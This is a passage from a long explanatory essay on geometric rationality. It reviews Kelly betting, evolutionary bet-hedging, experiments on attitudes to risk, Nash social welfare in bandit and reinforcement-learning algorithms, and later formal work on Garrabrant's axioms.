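$$g = \frac{pY - s}{Y - s}.$$

If this fraction is negative, no seeds should germinate. Otherwise, it equals the Kelly fraction. A germinating seed gives up a survival chance of $s$ in return for $Y$ seeds in a good year, which is a bet at odds of $b = (Y-s)/s$, and substituting those odds into the Kelly formula $f = (bp - q)/b$ gives the result. When a good year yields a great many seeds, the fraction is close to $p$, the probability of a good year.

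Suppose 60 percent of years are good, $Y$ is 10 and $s$ is one half. If every seed germinated, the average growth factor would be 6, but the first bad year would wipe out the plants. The geometric mean is highest when about 58 percent of seeds germinate. This raises it from zero to about 1.57 and lowers the average growth factor to about 3.7.

Cohen's model predicts that species with more variable success should hold back more seeds from germinating. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* reports this pattern in 21 years of records on desert annuals in Arizona, where the species whose reproduction varies most with rainfall have the lowest germination fractions. The species may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show on its own that their germination fractions are the best ones.

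Gremer, Kimball and Venable ran a stricter test in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (2016). They used long-term records on 12 species to calculate the best germination fractions, both within a year and from one year to the next, and compared them with what the plants did. The two matched well. The plants also seemed to time germination partly by predicting good conditions, so bet-hedging was only part of their strategy. Gremer and Venable had earlier found that the calculation matched the desert plants only if it included competition among seedlings, which Cohen's simple formula leaves out. Competition reduces the benefit of germinating in good years when many other seeds also germinate.

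A Californian wildflower, *Clarkia xantiana*, fits the theory less well. Researchers monitored 20 populations for 15 years, ran germination experiments for three, and compared the results with a model without competition. The best germination fractions in the model were two to five times the observed ones, and populations at greater risk didn't hold back more seeds. Competition might account for some of the gap, but bet-hedging alone doesn't explain the germination patterns of these plants.

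### Bacteria that switch

Field studies find strategies that already exist, but in 2009 Hubertus Beaumont and co-workers watched one evolve in the laboratory. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) reviews the experiment. The researchers grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in broth, alternating between still and shaken tubes every three days. At each transfer, they discarded every colony that looked like the type that had started the round, and started the next round with a single colony of a new type. They meant this to imitate an immune system, which attacks whatever has become common.

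By the ninth round, bacteria in two of the 12 lines had evolved to switch at random between two forms, one with a thick capsule and one mostly without. In the line the researchers analyzed genetically, the switching came from the last of nine mutations, a change to a single enzyme. The same mutation made the original strain switch, but it spread only because earlier mutations had left its immediate ancestor less fit.

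This is good evidence that selection can produce randomizing, but weaker evidence about which average selection maximizes. The experimenters excluded the common form at every transfer, so a line that never changed would have failed by the arithmetic measure too. Starting each round from a single colony also removed much of the disadvantage of producing badly adapted variants. Rainey and colleagues thought the exclusion and the single-colony bottleneck together explained the result, but acknowledged that the experiment hadn't proved this. They cite later simulations in which switching types spread even when they began rare and grew more slowly than their rivals. In those simulations, being different mattered more than being well suited to the next environment.

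### Growth and survival

A high geometric mean doesn't always go with the best chance of survival. In *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. Each growth factor was an average, and the actual number of offspring, always a whole number, varied around it. When the geometric mean was fixed at 0.95, which means eventual extinction, populations with larger swings in growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations.

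In another of their cases, a species divides its offspring between a safe habitat, where the growth factor is 0.98, and a risky one, where it is 0.7 in a third of years and 1.2 in the rest. Putting all the offspring in the risky habitat gives the highest arithmetic mean growth, while putting about 85 percent there gives the highest geometric mean. The simulations also favored a mixture, but the mixture that gave the species the best chance of survival depended on how many generations the simulations covered. Geometric mean fitness describes typical growth in a large population over a long time, and a small population can die out before that average matters.

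### Guessing in proportion

Probability matching is Garrabrant's most specific evidence about people. In experiments going back to 1951, people who repeatedly guess the outcome of a biased coin often guess each side about as often as it comes up, which costs them accuracy, as it did with the sealed box. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, show how this could have evolved. Each individual chooses between two actions. In 60 percent of generations, everyone who chose the first has three offspring and everyone who chose the second has none. In the other 40 percent, it is the reverse. If a share $x$ choose the first action, long-run growth is

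$$(3x)^{0.6}\,\big(3(1-x)\big)^{0.4},$$

which is highest at $x = 0.6$. The matching population grows by about 1.53 per generation. A population that always chose the first action would average 1.8 but die out in the first bad generation. With independent risk, always choosing the first action would grow by 1.8 and win.

Exact matching depends on wrong choices leaving no offspring. If a wrong choice left one offspring, the best share choosing the first action would rise to 70 percent, and if it left two, everyone should choose it. Brennan and Lo think this could explain why experiments find matching so inconsistently. This also means an inherited habit of matching would suit only quite extreme environments.

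Reasonable Deviations' *Probability matching and Kelly betting* (2022) argues that matching is irrational for an individual: a fox should grow a white coat if snow is more likely than not, whatever its genes predispose it to do. But Collins relays a point from the biologist Alan Grafen which suggests that a matcher isn't sacrificing itself for the species. Fitness depends on an individual's share of the next generation, and a survivor of a bad year has fewer competitors. If the first action has a 60 percent chance of success and 60 percent of $N$ individuals choose it, each of them can expect a share of $0.6/(0.6N)$, or $1/N$. Each of the others can expect $0.4/(0.4N)$, which is also $1/N$, so neither group would gain by switching.

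Psychologists have explanations for probability matching that don't require shared disasters. People often look for a pattern in a series of outcomes, and any pattern that fits a 60–40 series must include both outcomes. Matching may also be the first strategy that comes to mind, and people tend to drop it with enough practice or thought. Or they may be exploring, as in Thompson sampling, because payoffs outside the laboratory change. Since all of these explanations predict some matching, the guessing experiments are weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation.

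Ordinary risk aversion is weaker evidence still, because it can evolve without any geometric averaging. Suppose one, two or three meals let an animal raise 1, 2 or 2.5 offspring, respectively. An even gamble between one meal and three then gives 1.75 offspring on average, fewer than the 2 from a sure two meals. The animal should refuse the gamble even if its luck is independent of other animals' luck. If the whole population shared the same outcome, the geometric mean would be about 1.58, so there would be more reason to refuse. We therefore can't tell from people's dislike of risk which of these reasons shaped it.

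### The Copenhagen experiments

Two experiments in Copenhagen tested directly whether people average outcomes differently when winnings compound. The experiments come from ergodicity economics, a theory by the physicist Ole Peters that people try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over time. Maximizing the arithmetic expectation achieves this when gains and losses are fixed sums, and maximizing the geometric expectation does when they multiply wealth.

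*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) reports the first experiment. Participants began each of two days with about 155 dollars and learned by watching that certain images changed their wealth. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed amounts, and on the other they multiplied wealth by fixed factors. Participants then made 312 choices between gambles, each of which gave an even chance of one of two images. For each day, the researchers fitted a number describing how strongly a person avoids risk. It is 0 for an arithmetic maximizer of wealth and 1 for a geometric one.

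Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the test with more people and a preregistered plan. They also answered several criticisms of the first experiment by letting participants see their wealth, updating it immediately after every choice, and no longer keeping the training sequences within bounds.

| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
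|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 58 |
| Risk aversion when sums add | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Risk aversion when factors multiply | 1.15 | 1.06 |

All 58 participants in the second experiment were more cautious when their winnings multiplied. The researchers had excluded people with training in subjects such as finance and mathematics, so the participants probably weren't applying a formula they had studied. The behavior was less tidy than the fitted numbers suggest. On the 25 choices in the first experiment where the two kinds of maximizer would choose differently, participants took the geometric option 72 percent of the time when winnings multiplied, but still took it 49 percent of the time when winnings were added.

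Other results also support this, but less clearly. Skjold and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could bet repeatedly on a biased coin with a Kelly stake of 20 percent. They staked about 15 percent on average, but the stakes varied widely between people and from one bet to the next. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) made a separate comparison of adding and multiplying gambles, testing people with and without a time limit. Skjold and colleagues report that people were more cautious with multiplying gambles only when they had to decide quickly. We'd expect this if the caution were instinctive.

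Collins, who had criticized the first experiment, called the second a strong result but had doubts about its design. Choosing between images instead of numbers adds ambiguity. Participants' pay also depended on their share of the points within a group of ten, which limits how much a large win is worth. Peters, the theory's main proponent, is one of the authors, so a replication by skeptics would be useful.

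Collins's most interesting objection is that participants seem to have considered only their wealth inside the game. Someone with 10,000 dollars in savings who geometrically maximized total wealth would have played almost like an arithmetic maximizer in both sessions, because the payment averaged only about 75 dollars. The participants instead behaved geometrically with respect to their in-game wealth, and explaining that requires some psychology as well as the mathematics of growth.

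The results fit the long-run case for Kelly betting better than Garrabrant's argument from possible selves. The worst image in the second experiment's adding session took away 407 of the 1,000 starting points. Possible selves who bargained over each gamble separately would have been cautious about such losses, whether or not winnings compounded. But the participants were close to risk-neutral, like Kelly's gambler who has a dollar a week to bet.

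Skjold and colleagues conclude that people evolved the ability to adapt their attitude to risk within minutes, rather than one fixed attitude. If so, people didn't evolve to be geometric maximizers in general, though they may have evolved to notice when multiplying is appropriate. We can't tell from the experiments whether that ability is inherited or comes from a lifetime of experience with savings and debts.

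They also don't test the prediction that sets Robson's model apart, that people should fear shared risks more than independent ones. Each participant faced separate coin tosses in both sessions. A test could offer a group the same gamble twice, first with a coin for each person and then with a single coin for everybody.

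## What happens when learning algorithms maximize a product of benefits?

Natural selection multiplies because of how populations grow, but some machine-learning researchers have chosen to maximize a product for the sake of fairness. They arrived at this objective independently of Garrabrant and call it Nash social welfare, which is the product, or the geometric mean, of the benefits to everyone a decision affects. Their work shows what happens when an agent has to maximize the product while still learning what the benefits are.

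### One lunch for two people

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. Each choice usually yields one reward, and the aim is to find the best action. In *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hossain, Micha and Shah study a version where each action gives a different reward to each of several people. The learner tries to maximize the product of their expected rewards.

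Suppose an office orders the same lunch for Priya and Tom every day. Curry is worth 1 to Priya and nothing to Tom, and pizza is worth 0.2 to Priya and 0.6 to Tom. If the office orders curry with probability $p$, the product of their expected rewards is

$$(0.2 + 0.8p) \times 0.6(1-p),$$

which peaks at $p = 3/8$.

| Policy | Priya expects | Tom expects | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always curry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
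| Always pizza | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Curry with probability 3/8 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.1875 |

The best policy chooses among lunches at random with set probabilities, as it did between the two patients who needed one kidney. If there were only one person to please, a single action would be best. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, four people out of ten benefit only from one action and the other six only from another, so the best policy takes the first action 40 percent of the time.

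Randomizing makes the office's total an eighth lower than it could have been. Unlike the best $p$, the total depends on how we scale each person's rewards.

### How quickly can it learn?

Regret here is the gap between the best distribution's product and the learner's, added up over $T$ rounds. Hossain and colleagues' simplest method tries every action a set number of times, then sticks with the distribution that has the highest estimated product. Their best method adds a bonus to the product for actions it has rarely tried, but they didn't know whether a computer could find its choices efficiently. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, solved this problem by adding the bonus to each person's estimated rewards. The logarithm of the product then stays concave, so standard optimization methods work.

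The table gives the bounds for $N$ people and $K$ actions, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Bound on regret | Main term for ten people and ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, exploring first | $N^{2/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $10\,T^{2/3}$ |
| Hossain and colleagues, with a bonus | the smaller of $NK\sqrt{T}$ and $N^{1/2}K^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ | $100\sqrt{T}$ |
| Jones and colleagues, efficient | $\sqrt{NKT} + NK$ | $10\sqrt{T}$ |
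| Jones and colleagues, slow to compute | $\sqrt{KT} + N^2K$ | $3.2\sqrt{T}$ |

These bounds are weaker than they look because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. Suppose the best distribution gives each of 20 people half of the maximum reward, so the product is about one in a million. A learner that gave one person nothing in every round, making the product zero, would have a total regret of less than 1 after a million rounds. Jones and colleagues' proof relies on this effect, since the regret for a round is negligible when many people expect well below the maximum.

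Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, use the geometric mean instead of the product. The best distribution is the same, but mistakes count for much more when someone's benefit is near zero. If nine people out of ten get 1, raising the tenth from 0 to 0.001 raises the product by 0.001 but the geometric mean by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that regret can grow as fast as $T^{(N-1)/N}$, whatever the algorithm, and give a method that achieves this rate. With ten people, halving the average loss per round could take about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many if regret were proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

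In another setting, rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. If the learner sees only the rewards of the action it took, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss shrinks to zero, with either the product or the geometric mean. If it sees every action's rewards afterward, regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ is possible again, even for the geometric mean. One of the bounds for this case doesn't depend on the number of people.

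### Patients who arrive one at a time

The parties can also be successive users. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) give the example of a drug trial in which each round treats a new patient. The average benefit could be high even if the first few patients were subjected to careless experiments. Barman and colleagues therefore define Nash regret as the best drug's average benefit minus the geometric mean of all the patients' expected benefits.

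A standard learning rule can fail this test completely. The rule picks the action with the highest plausible reward, given the uncertainty in its estimates. If one treatment always works and another almost never does, the rule gives the worse treatment to about a dozen of 1,000 patients, so the average benefit is nearly 0.99. But which patients will get it is almost certain in advance, so each of them has practically no chance of benefiting, and the geometric mean is below 0.001.

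Barman and colleagues' algorithm starts by assigning treatments at random, so each early patient has a fair chance of getting the best one. With $k$ treatments and $T$ patients, its Nash regret is at most about $\sqrt{k \log T / T}$. No algorithm can guarantee an ordinary average regret much lower than that, so this kind of fairness barely slows learning in the worst case.

*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) shows that the standard rule needs only a small change to be nearly optimal for Nash regret. It must first explore at random, for a period whose length depends on the rewards seen so far. In simulations with 50 actions, this method's Nash regret fell faster than that of Barman and colleagues' algorithm. The paper also studies a family of averages that runs from the arithmetic mean, through the geometric mean, to the minimum. The geometric mean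 is the most egalitarian of these for which the paper proves the same rate of learning as for the arithmetic mean. Beyond it, the guarantee weakens exponentially as the average approaches the minimum, and at the minimum it guarantees nothing.

*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026), by the same researchers, studies actions described by $d$ features. It lowers the bound on Nash regret from a multiple of $d^{5/4}$ to a multiple of $d$, which is about a third as large for 100 features. The most informative actions to test might have almost no expected reward, so testing them could sharply lower the geometric mean. The algorithm therefore spends about half its exploration rounds choosing from a random mixture of actions, and the mixture's expected reward is at least $1/(d+1)$ of the best action's. The algorithm did better than the earlier method on problems built from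 two sets of web-search data.

### Does a chance of the better drug count?

Multiplying patients' expected benefits counts a fair chance of getting the better drug as a benefit, even for a patient who then gets the worse one. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a trial happens only once, so its fairness should depend on the treatments people actually receive. He takes the geometric mean within each possible run of the trial, then averages over the runs. Barman and colleagues had considered this version but preferred to judge each patient's prospects in advance. They rejected a third version, which multiplies the outcomes themselves, because one patient who doesn't benefit makes the product zero even if everyone gets the best drug.

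Suppose a trial has 100 patients and two drugs, and the better drug helps 90 percent of those who take it. A coin flip decides which drug each of the first ten patients gets, and everyone after that gets the better one.

| What the score multiplies | Worse drug helps 10 percent | Worse drug never helps |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's chance of benefiting, before the coin flip | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Each patient's chance, given the drug received | 0.807 | 0.001 |
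| Whether each patient benefited | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Ghosh proves that learning can be about as fast by his measure as by Barman and colleagues', but only if every action has a positive average reward. If one drug is useless, any learner that tries it scores zero for that run, and a learner that never tries it can't find out that it is useless. The lowest average reward has little effect on his bound as long as it is above zero, and the learner doesn't need to know it.

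### Two towns and one van

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, and each can affect what it can do later. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery company whose learning system neglects some places. When its engineers increase the reward for deliveries there, the system neglects other places instead. Fan and colleagues propose keeping a separate total reward for each place and maximizing the geometric mean of the totals.

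That leaves a choice about when to take the mean. Suppose a van serves two towns. If it favors one for a day, it delivers 16 parcels there and 4 in the other. If it splits the day between them, it loses time on the road and delivers 9 in each.

| Policy for one day | Total | Geometric mean of expected deliveries | Expected geometric mean of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin to decide which town to favor | 20 | 10 | 8 |
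| Divide the day | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The coin scores higher on the first measure, and dividing the day scores higher on the second. Researchers call these measures the scalarized expected return and the expected scalarized return, respectively, as *gTLO* (2022) explains, and the two generally differ unless the objective is a weighted sum. Fan and colleagues chose the second because a policy can look fair by the first and still produce an unfair outcome on every run.

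The answer also depends on how long a run lasts. Over two days, the van could favor each town once and deliver 20 parcels to each, while splitting each day between them would deliver only 18 to each. Alternating is therefore best by both measures. Someone has to decide over what period the towns should receive equal deliveries, because the objective doesn't specify one.

### Why the agent has to remember

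An agent that maximizes a sum can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every plan. If it maximizes a product instead, its past rewards change how much the next one is worth. If the van favored the first town yesterday, it should favor the second today, even though the roads and parcels are the same.

Fan and colleagues give an extreme example with ten users. A randomly chosen user first gets one unit of reward, and the agent then chooses nine users to get a unit each. If the agent remembers who already has a unit, it can leave that user out, so everyone ends up with one unit and the geometric mean is 1. If its choice can't depend on the past, it has only a 10 percent chance of leaving out that user. Otherwise someone gets nothing and the geometric mean is 0, so the expected geometric mean is 0.1. The total reward is 10 units in both cases.

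This makes the best policy hard to compute. Fan and colleagues prove it by turning the hard problem of dividing indivisible items into a reinforcement learning problem. The items appear one at a time, and each action gives the current item to one person. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest geometric mean, even when nothing is random. However, an efficient method can find the randomized policy that maximizes the product of expected returns.

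*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, by Peng, Tian and Fain, presents an algorithm that includes the time and the rewards collected so far in the agent's description of its situation. For smooth objectives and a fixed number of reward types, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in time that grows polynomially with the sizes of the numbers involved.

Learning the policy from experience may be harder still. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) gives a lower bound on regret that contains the factor $(H/2)^n$, for $n$ people and runs of $H$ steps. But if each person can collect up to $H$ units of benefit, the product itself can be as large as $H^n$, so much of the bound's growth probably comes from the choice of units. The units had the opposite effect in the bandit problem, where multiplying numbers below 1 made regret look small.

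### Taxis and swords

Fan and colleagues' own algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, estimates the future rewards of each user separately. It adds them to what the user already has, then takes the action with the highest geometric mean. Its estimates always settle down as it learns, though not necessarily on the best policy. They compared it with three alternatives:

- an agent that maximizes a weighted sum, with the weights that gave the best Nash welfare;
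- an agent that takes turns maximizing each user's reward, switching after the best fixed interval;
- an agent with the same estimates as Welfare Q-Learning that ignores past rewards when it acts.

In the first test, a taxi on a grid could carry one passenger at a time between several pairs of places, and each pair counted as a user. Each episode lasted 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. The weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because it favored the shortest trips and no set of weights made it serve every pair. Taking turns among the pairs, switching every 227 steps, did nearly as well as Welfare Q-Learning.

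In the second test, the agent collected gold, gems and swords that appeared at random. Welfare Q-Learning again had the highest Nash welfare. Taking turns worked less well here, because an agent looking for one resource ignored others nearby. The agent that maximized the weighted sum mostly neglected swords. Raising the reward for a sword to 50 made this agent collect swords and neglect gems, but barely changed the mixture that Welfare Q-Learning collected.

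An algorithm designed to maximize Nash welfare should score well on it, so these rankings are evidence that the algorithm works, not that Nash welfare is the right objective. A taxi company that cares only about the number of trips would be right to choose the weighted sum. The sword result is more informative about the framework because it shows in practice that nobody has to put different kinds of reward on a common scale.

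Early in a run, most users have no reward, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Fan and colleagues add a constant $\lambda$ to each user's reward before taking the logarithm, much as Garrabrant added a dollar to wealth. The size of the constant matters here too. Suppose one policy gives two users 100 and 0, and another gives them 5 each. If $\lambda$ is 1, the products are 101 and 36, so the agent chooses the first policy and the second user gets nothing. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the products are about 10 and 26, so it chooses the equal policy. The constant also brings back some dependence on scale. If we multiplied all the rewards by 10 and left $\lambda$ at 1, the agent would switch to the equal policy.

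### Language models and the other Nash

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments about which of two responses is better, and people disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling everyone's judgments to train one reward model already applies an unstated rule for combining preferences. The survey lists several methods that make the rule more explicit, but describes some of the work as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

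*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains that one of these methods, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player offers a response, and the score depends on how much of the population prefers one to the other. The method is unrelated to Nash social welfare. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) does present the Nash bargaining solution, but the paper addresses how to credit the separate parts of a response.

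The equilibrium and the Nash welfare maximum can lead to different behavior. Suppose 60 percent of users want short answers and 40 percent want long ones, and a short or long answer is worth 1 to users who want that length and 0 to the others. In the equilibrium, the model always gives short answers, because a majority prefers them. A model that maximized Nash welfare would give short answers 60 percent of the time. If medium-length answers worth 0.7 to everyone were also possible, the model maximizing Nash welfare would always give those, but the equilibrium would still be to always give short answers.

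To train a model this way, a developer would need a zero point for each user, and comparisons between responses don't provide one. In the usual statistical model of such judgments, the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 1 to every reward wouldn't change how well the rewards fit the judgments, but it would make answers of the wrong length worth half as much as the right ones instead of nothing. With only short and long answers available, maximizing Nash welfare would then give short answers 80 percent of the time. If the wrong length were worth two thirds as much as the right one, users who want long answers would never get them.

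## What have others proved or built from the proposal?

Garrabrant presented geometric rationality as "a cluster of techniques and behaviors" and considered his one formal definition provisional. He gave up the independence axiom without replacing it, and had no general rule for choosing weights. Others have since proved some solid results, but the most general ones have few implications for what anyone should do.

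### In search of a weaker axiom

In April 2023, Garrabrant asked LessWrong's readers a mathematical question. Suppose we keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replace independence with two weaker conditions:

- If lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, any mixture of the two is at least as good as B.
- If mixing some of A into B doesn't improve on B, then A is no better than B.

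Both conditions follow from independence. Someone who meets them can prefer a coin flip to either of its outcomes, but can't consider the flip worse than both outcomes.

Garrabrant wanted to know whether these conditions guarantee that a concave function represents the preferences. A function over lotteries is concave if every mixture scores at least the average of its component lotteries' scores, weighted by their shares in the mixture. For an expected-utility maximizer, the mixture's score always equals that average. The geometric expectation of several parties' expected utilities is concave, so if the conditions had guaranteed a concave representation, simple axioms would have defined a class of agents that includes Garrabrant's.

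The answer is no. A commenter described someone who dislikes one certain outcome and is indifferent among all other lotteries, even those that almost always lead to it. This person meets all five conditions, but any function that represents the preferences has a sudden jump. Garrabrant then stopped asking for a continuous function, and found a counterexample to the remaining question himself. Let $x$ be the probability of the first of two outcomes, and suppose an agent ranks lotteries by

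$$u(x) = \tfrac12 - \left(x-\tfrac13\right)^3\left(x-\tfrac23\right).$$

This rises until $x = 7/12$ and falls afterward, so it satisfies the conditions. But it isn't concave, because the curve is level at $x = 1/3$ and then rises again.

Only the ranking matters, so we could try to repair the curve by relabeling the scores with any increasing function. To remove the level spot at 1/3, where the score is 0.5, we would have to stretch the scores around 0.5 infinitely. But the lottery at $x = 2/3$ also scores 0.5, and the curve falls at an ordinary rate there. Near 1/3, $x$ has to change by about 0.015 to raise the score by a millionth, while near 2/3 a change of 0.000027 lowers it by the same amount. The stretching would therefore make the curve fall vertically at 2/3. A concave curve never becomes less steep once it starts falling, so it can't fall vertically with a third of its range left.

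A weaker result holds when there are finitely many outcomes. The three original axioms and the first new condition then guarantee a quasi-concave function, which means that a mixture of two lotteries never scores below the worse one. Another commenter proved this by finding a worst lottery and a best one, and showing that mixtures of the two never get worse as the share of the best one rises. By continuity, every lottery is as good as some such mixture, so the share of the best lottery in that mixture can serve as the score. Garrabrant doubted that any neat set of axioms would get from quasi-concavity to concavity.

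### An adversary who picks the scales

Economists have studied concave preferences over lotteries for their own reasons. In *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023) prove that a function over lotteries is concave and never jumps down at the limit of a sequence exactly when it gives the worst-case expected utility when an adversary picks the utility function after you pick the lottery.

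For a geometric maximizer, we can say what the adversary does. Take the two equally weighted patients who need the same kidney, and let $p$ be the first one's chance of getting it. The adversary multiplies the first patient's utility by some $\lambda$, divides the second's by $\lambda$, and averages them. If $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the lowest possible result is the geometric score:

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \min_{\lambda>0}\ \tfrac12\left(\lambda p + \frac{1-p}{\lambda}\right).$$

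At $p = 0.9$, the adversary divides the first patient's utility by three and triples the second's, so that both become 0.3. We also equalized the parties' utilities to find scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree. Multiplying utilities is therefore equivalent to adding them under the most pessimistic exchange rate. If the first patient is certain to get the kidney, the adversary has no best choice, because a smaller $\lambda$ always lowers the average further. Corrao and colleagues found errors in three earlier papers by other economists, who had overlooked cases like this.

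The same work suggests a way around Garrabrant's counterexample. Corrao and colleagues construct preferences in which one guaranteed outcome is best, and mixing it into two lotteries never changes their ranking. This limited form of independence lets them represent a quasi-concave ranking with a concave function.

A geometric maximizer violates even this limited condition. Suppose option A gives two parties 1 and 0.2, and option B gives them 0.5 each. B has the higher product, 0.25 against 0.2. If we mix each option half and half with an outcome worth 1 to both parties, A becomes 1 and 0.6, and B becomes 0.75 each. A now has the higher product, 0.6 against 0.5625.

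But we can use the worst outcome in the argument instead. If nobody gets the kidney, both patients have zero utility, so mixing in that outcome multiplies everyone's expected utility by the same number. This never changes the ranking by products, which is enough to get from a quasi-concave function to a concave one. However, we have to assume that some outcome gives everybody zero utility. An axiom that mixing in this outcome preserves the ranking also wouldn't single out the product, because maximizing the lowest utility satisfies it too.

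### Weights that fit any deal

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* is part of a 2024 series on "geometric utilitarianism". An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. The main theorem is that every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted product of utilities, as long as lotteries are available and nobody's utility can fall below zero. If everyone's utility at that outcome is positive, we can choose weights that make it the only maximum.

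The example of Ann and Ben shows how to find the weights. If Ann's utility is $a$, Ben's can be at most $1 - a^2$. Suppose they settle on 0.8 for Ann and 0.36 for Ben.

1. At this point, a little more utility for Ann costs Ben 1.6 times as much. No available outcome has a higher value of $1.6a + b$ than this one, which has 1.64.
2. Treat 1.64 as a budget, with Ann's utility costing 1.6 per unit and Ben's costing 1. The deal spends 1.28 on Ann, which is 78 percent.
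3. Someone who maximizes a weighted product on a fixed budget spends it in proportion to the weights, as when dividing 100 dollars. With weights of 0.78 and 0.22, the deal is therefore the best point on the budget line.
4. No available outcome lies beyond that line, so the deal is also the best available outcome.

A weighted sum can also make any Pareto-optimal outcome a maximum, but other outcomes often tie with it. If Maya and Leo divide 100 dollars that both value linearly, equal weights in the sum make every division equally good, and raising Maya's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 gives her everything instead of nothing. With a weighted product, the same change raises her share from 49 dollars to 51. The series proves that the outcomes chosen by a weighted product always shift smoothly as the weights change, as long as all the weights are positive.

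This is an advantage for anyone who has to set the weights. But the theorem excludes very little as a description of behavior, because every efficient deal fits it. If Ann takes 0.99 and leaves Ben 0.02, we can describe the deal as maximizing a weighted product in which her weight is about 0.99.

The series compares the theorem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But a utility function inferred from some of an agent's choices predicts its other choices, while the weights inferred from one deal may not apply to the next. Suppose Ann and Ben always use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. In the first deal they would get 0.618 each, which implies a weight of 0.55 for Ann. If they then shared something whose utilities always added up to 1, they would get 0.5 each, which implies a weight of 0.5. The theorem fits both deals, but equal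 weights fixed beforehand would have wrongly predicted 0.577 for Ann in the first.

The author recognizes most of this. The series divides moral decisions into three tasks (listing the permissible options, choosing the weights, and combining the two) and offers a solution only to the third. Even for that task, multiplying utilities isn't the only way to avoid comparing people's units. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) thinks a rational arbitrator can't prefer a coin flip between two outcomes to both of them, and so adds utilities after scaling each person's from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at their best available outcome.

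### Rebuilding the agent

In December 2025, a reader who had found the original posts hard to follow rebuilt the framework on LessWrong as a design for an agent. The reconstruction starts with ordinary expected-utility maximizers, each with its own beliefs and goals, and combines them by weighted Nash bargaining. The author then derives three of Garrabrant's techniques by changing who the parties are:

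| Technique | Parties | Each party's payoff | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Possible worlds | Its probability in the new beliefs | Its old probability |
| Thompson sampling | Actions | The chance that the agent takes it | The probability that it is best |
| Kelly betting | Results of the bet | The share of money staked on it | The probability of that result |

The author found it odd that the payoff is always a kind of representation, never something like money or happiness. But this kind of payoff explains why the derivations are so easy. In each row, the parties divide a fixed total, and maximizing a weighted product of their shares always divides it in proportion to the weights. The choice of parties and payoffs therefore determines nearly all of each result.

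The author offers a new version of Kelly betting, treating it as Thompson sampling by someone who can take several actions at once, and lets one party pay another not to bet. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a winning one-dollar bet makes a profit of two dollars on heads or 50 cents on tails. With 100 dollars, the part of you that bets on heads would stake 60 and the part that bets on tails would stake 40. The tails bet would make a profit of 20 dollars if it won, so heads-you can instead set aside 20 of its 60 dollars for tails-you, who then doesn't bet. Heads-you bets the other 40, which is the Kelly stake. You end up with 180 dollars after heads or 60 after tails, exactly as if you had made both bets.

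This shortcut works only if the bookmaker takes no cut. If winning bets on either side earn 95 cents per dollar staked, the shortcut gives a stake of $22, while the Kelly stake is $17.89. They differ because under the shortcut the other party gets exactly what it would have won, so heads-you keeps everything saved by avoiding the bookmaker's cut, whereas the Nash bargain gives those savings to tails-you.

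The author acknowledges several gaps. With three or more parties, it is unclear what each would get if only some of them cooperated, so the reconstruction assumes that everyone acts alone unless all agree. It leaves out threats and contracts, and has the same cross terms that we saw when groups bargain with each other. At the lowest level, every party is still an expected-utility maximizer. The author tried to replace these maximizers with simple agents that each count one thing in the world, but succeeded only in special cases, and assumes without proof that an updateless agent would avoid exploitation.

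### Reviews and rival names

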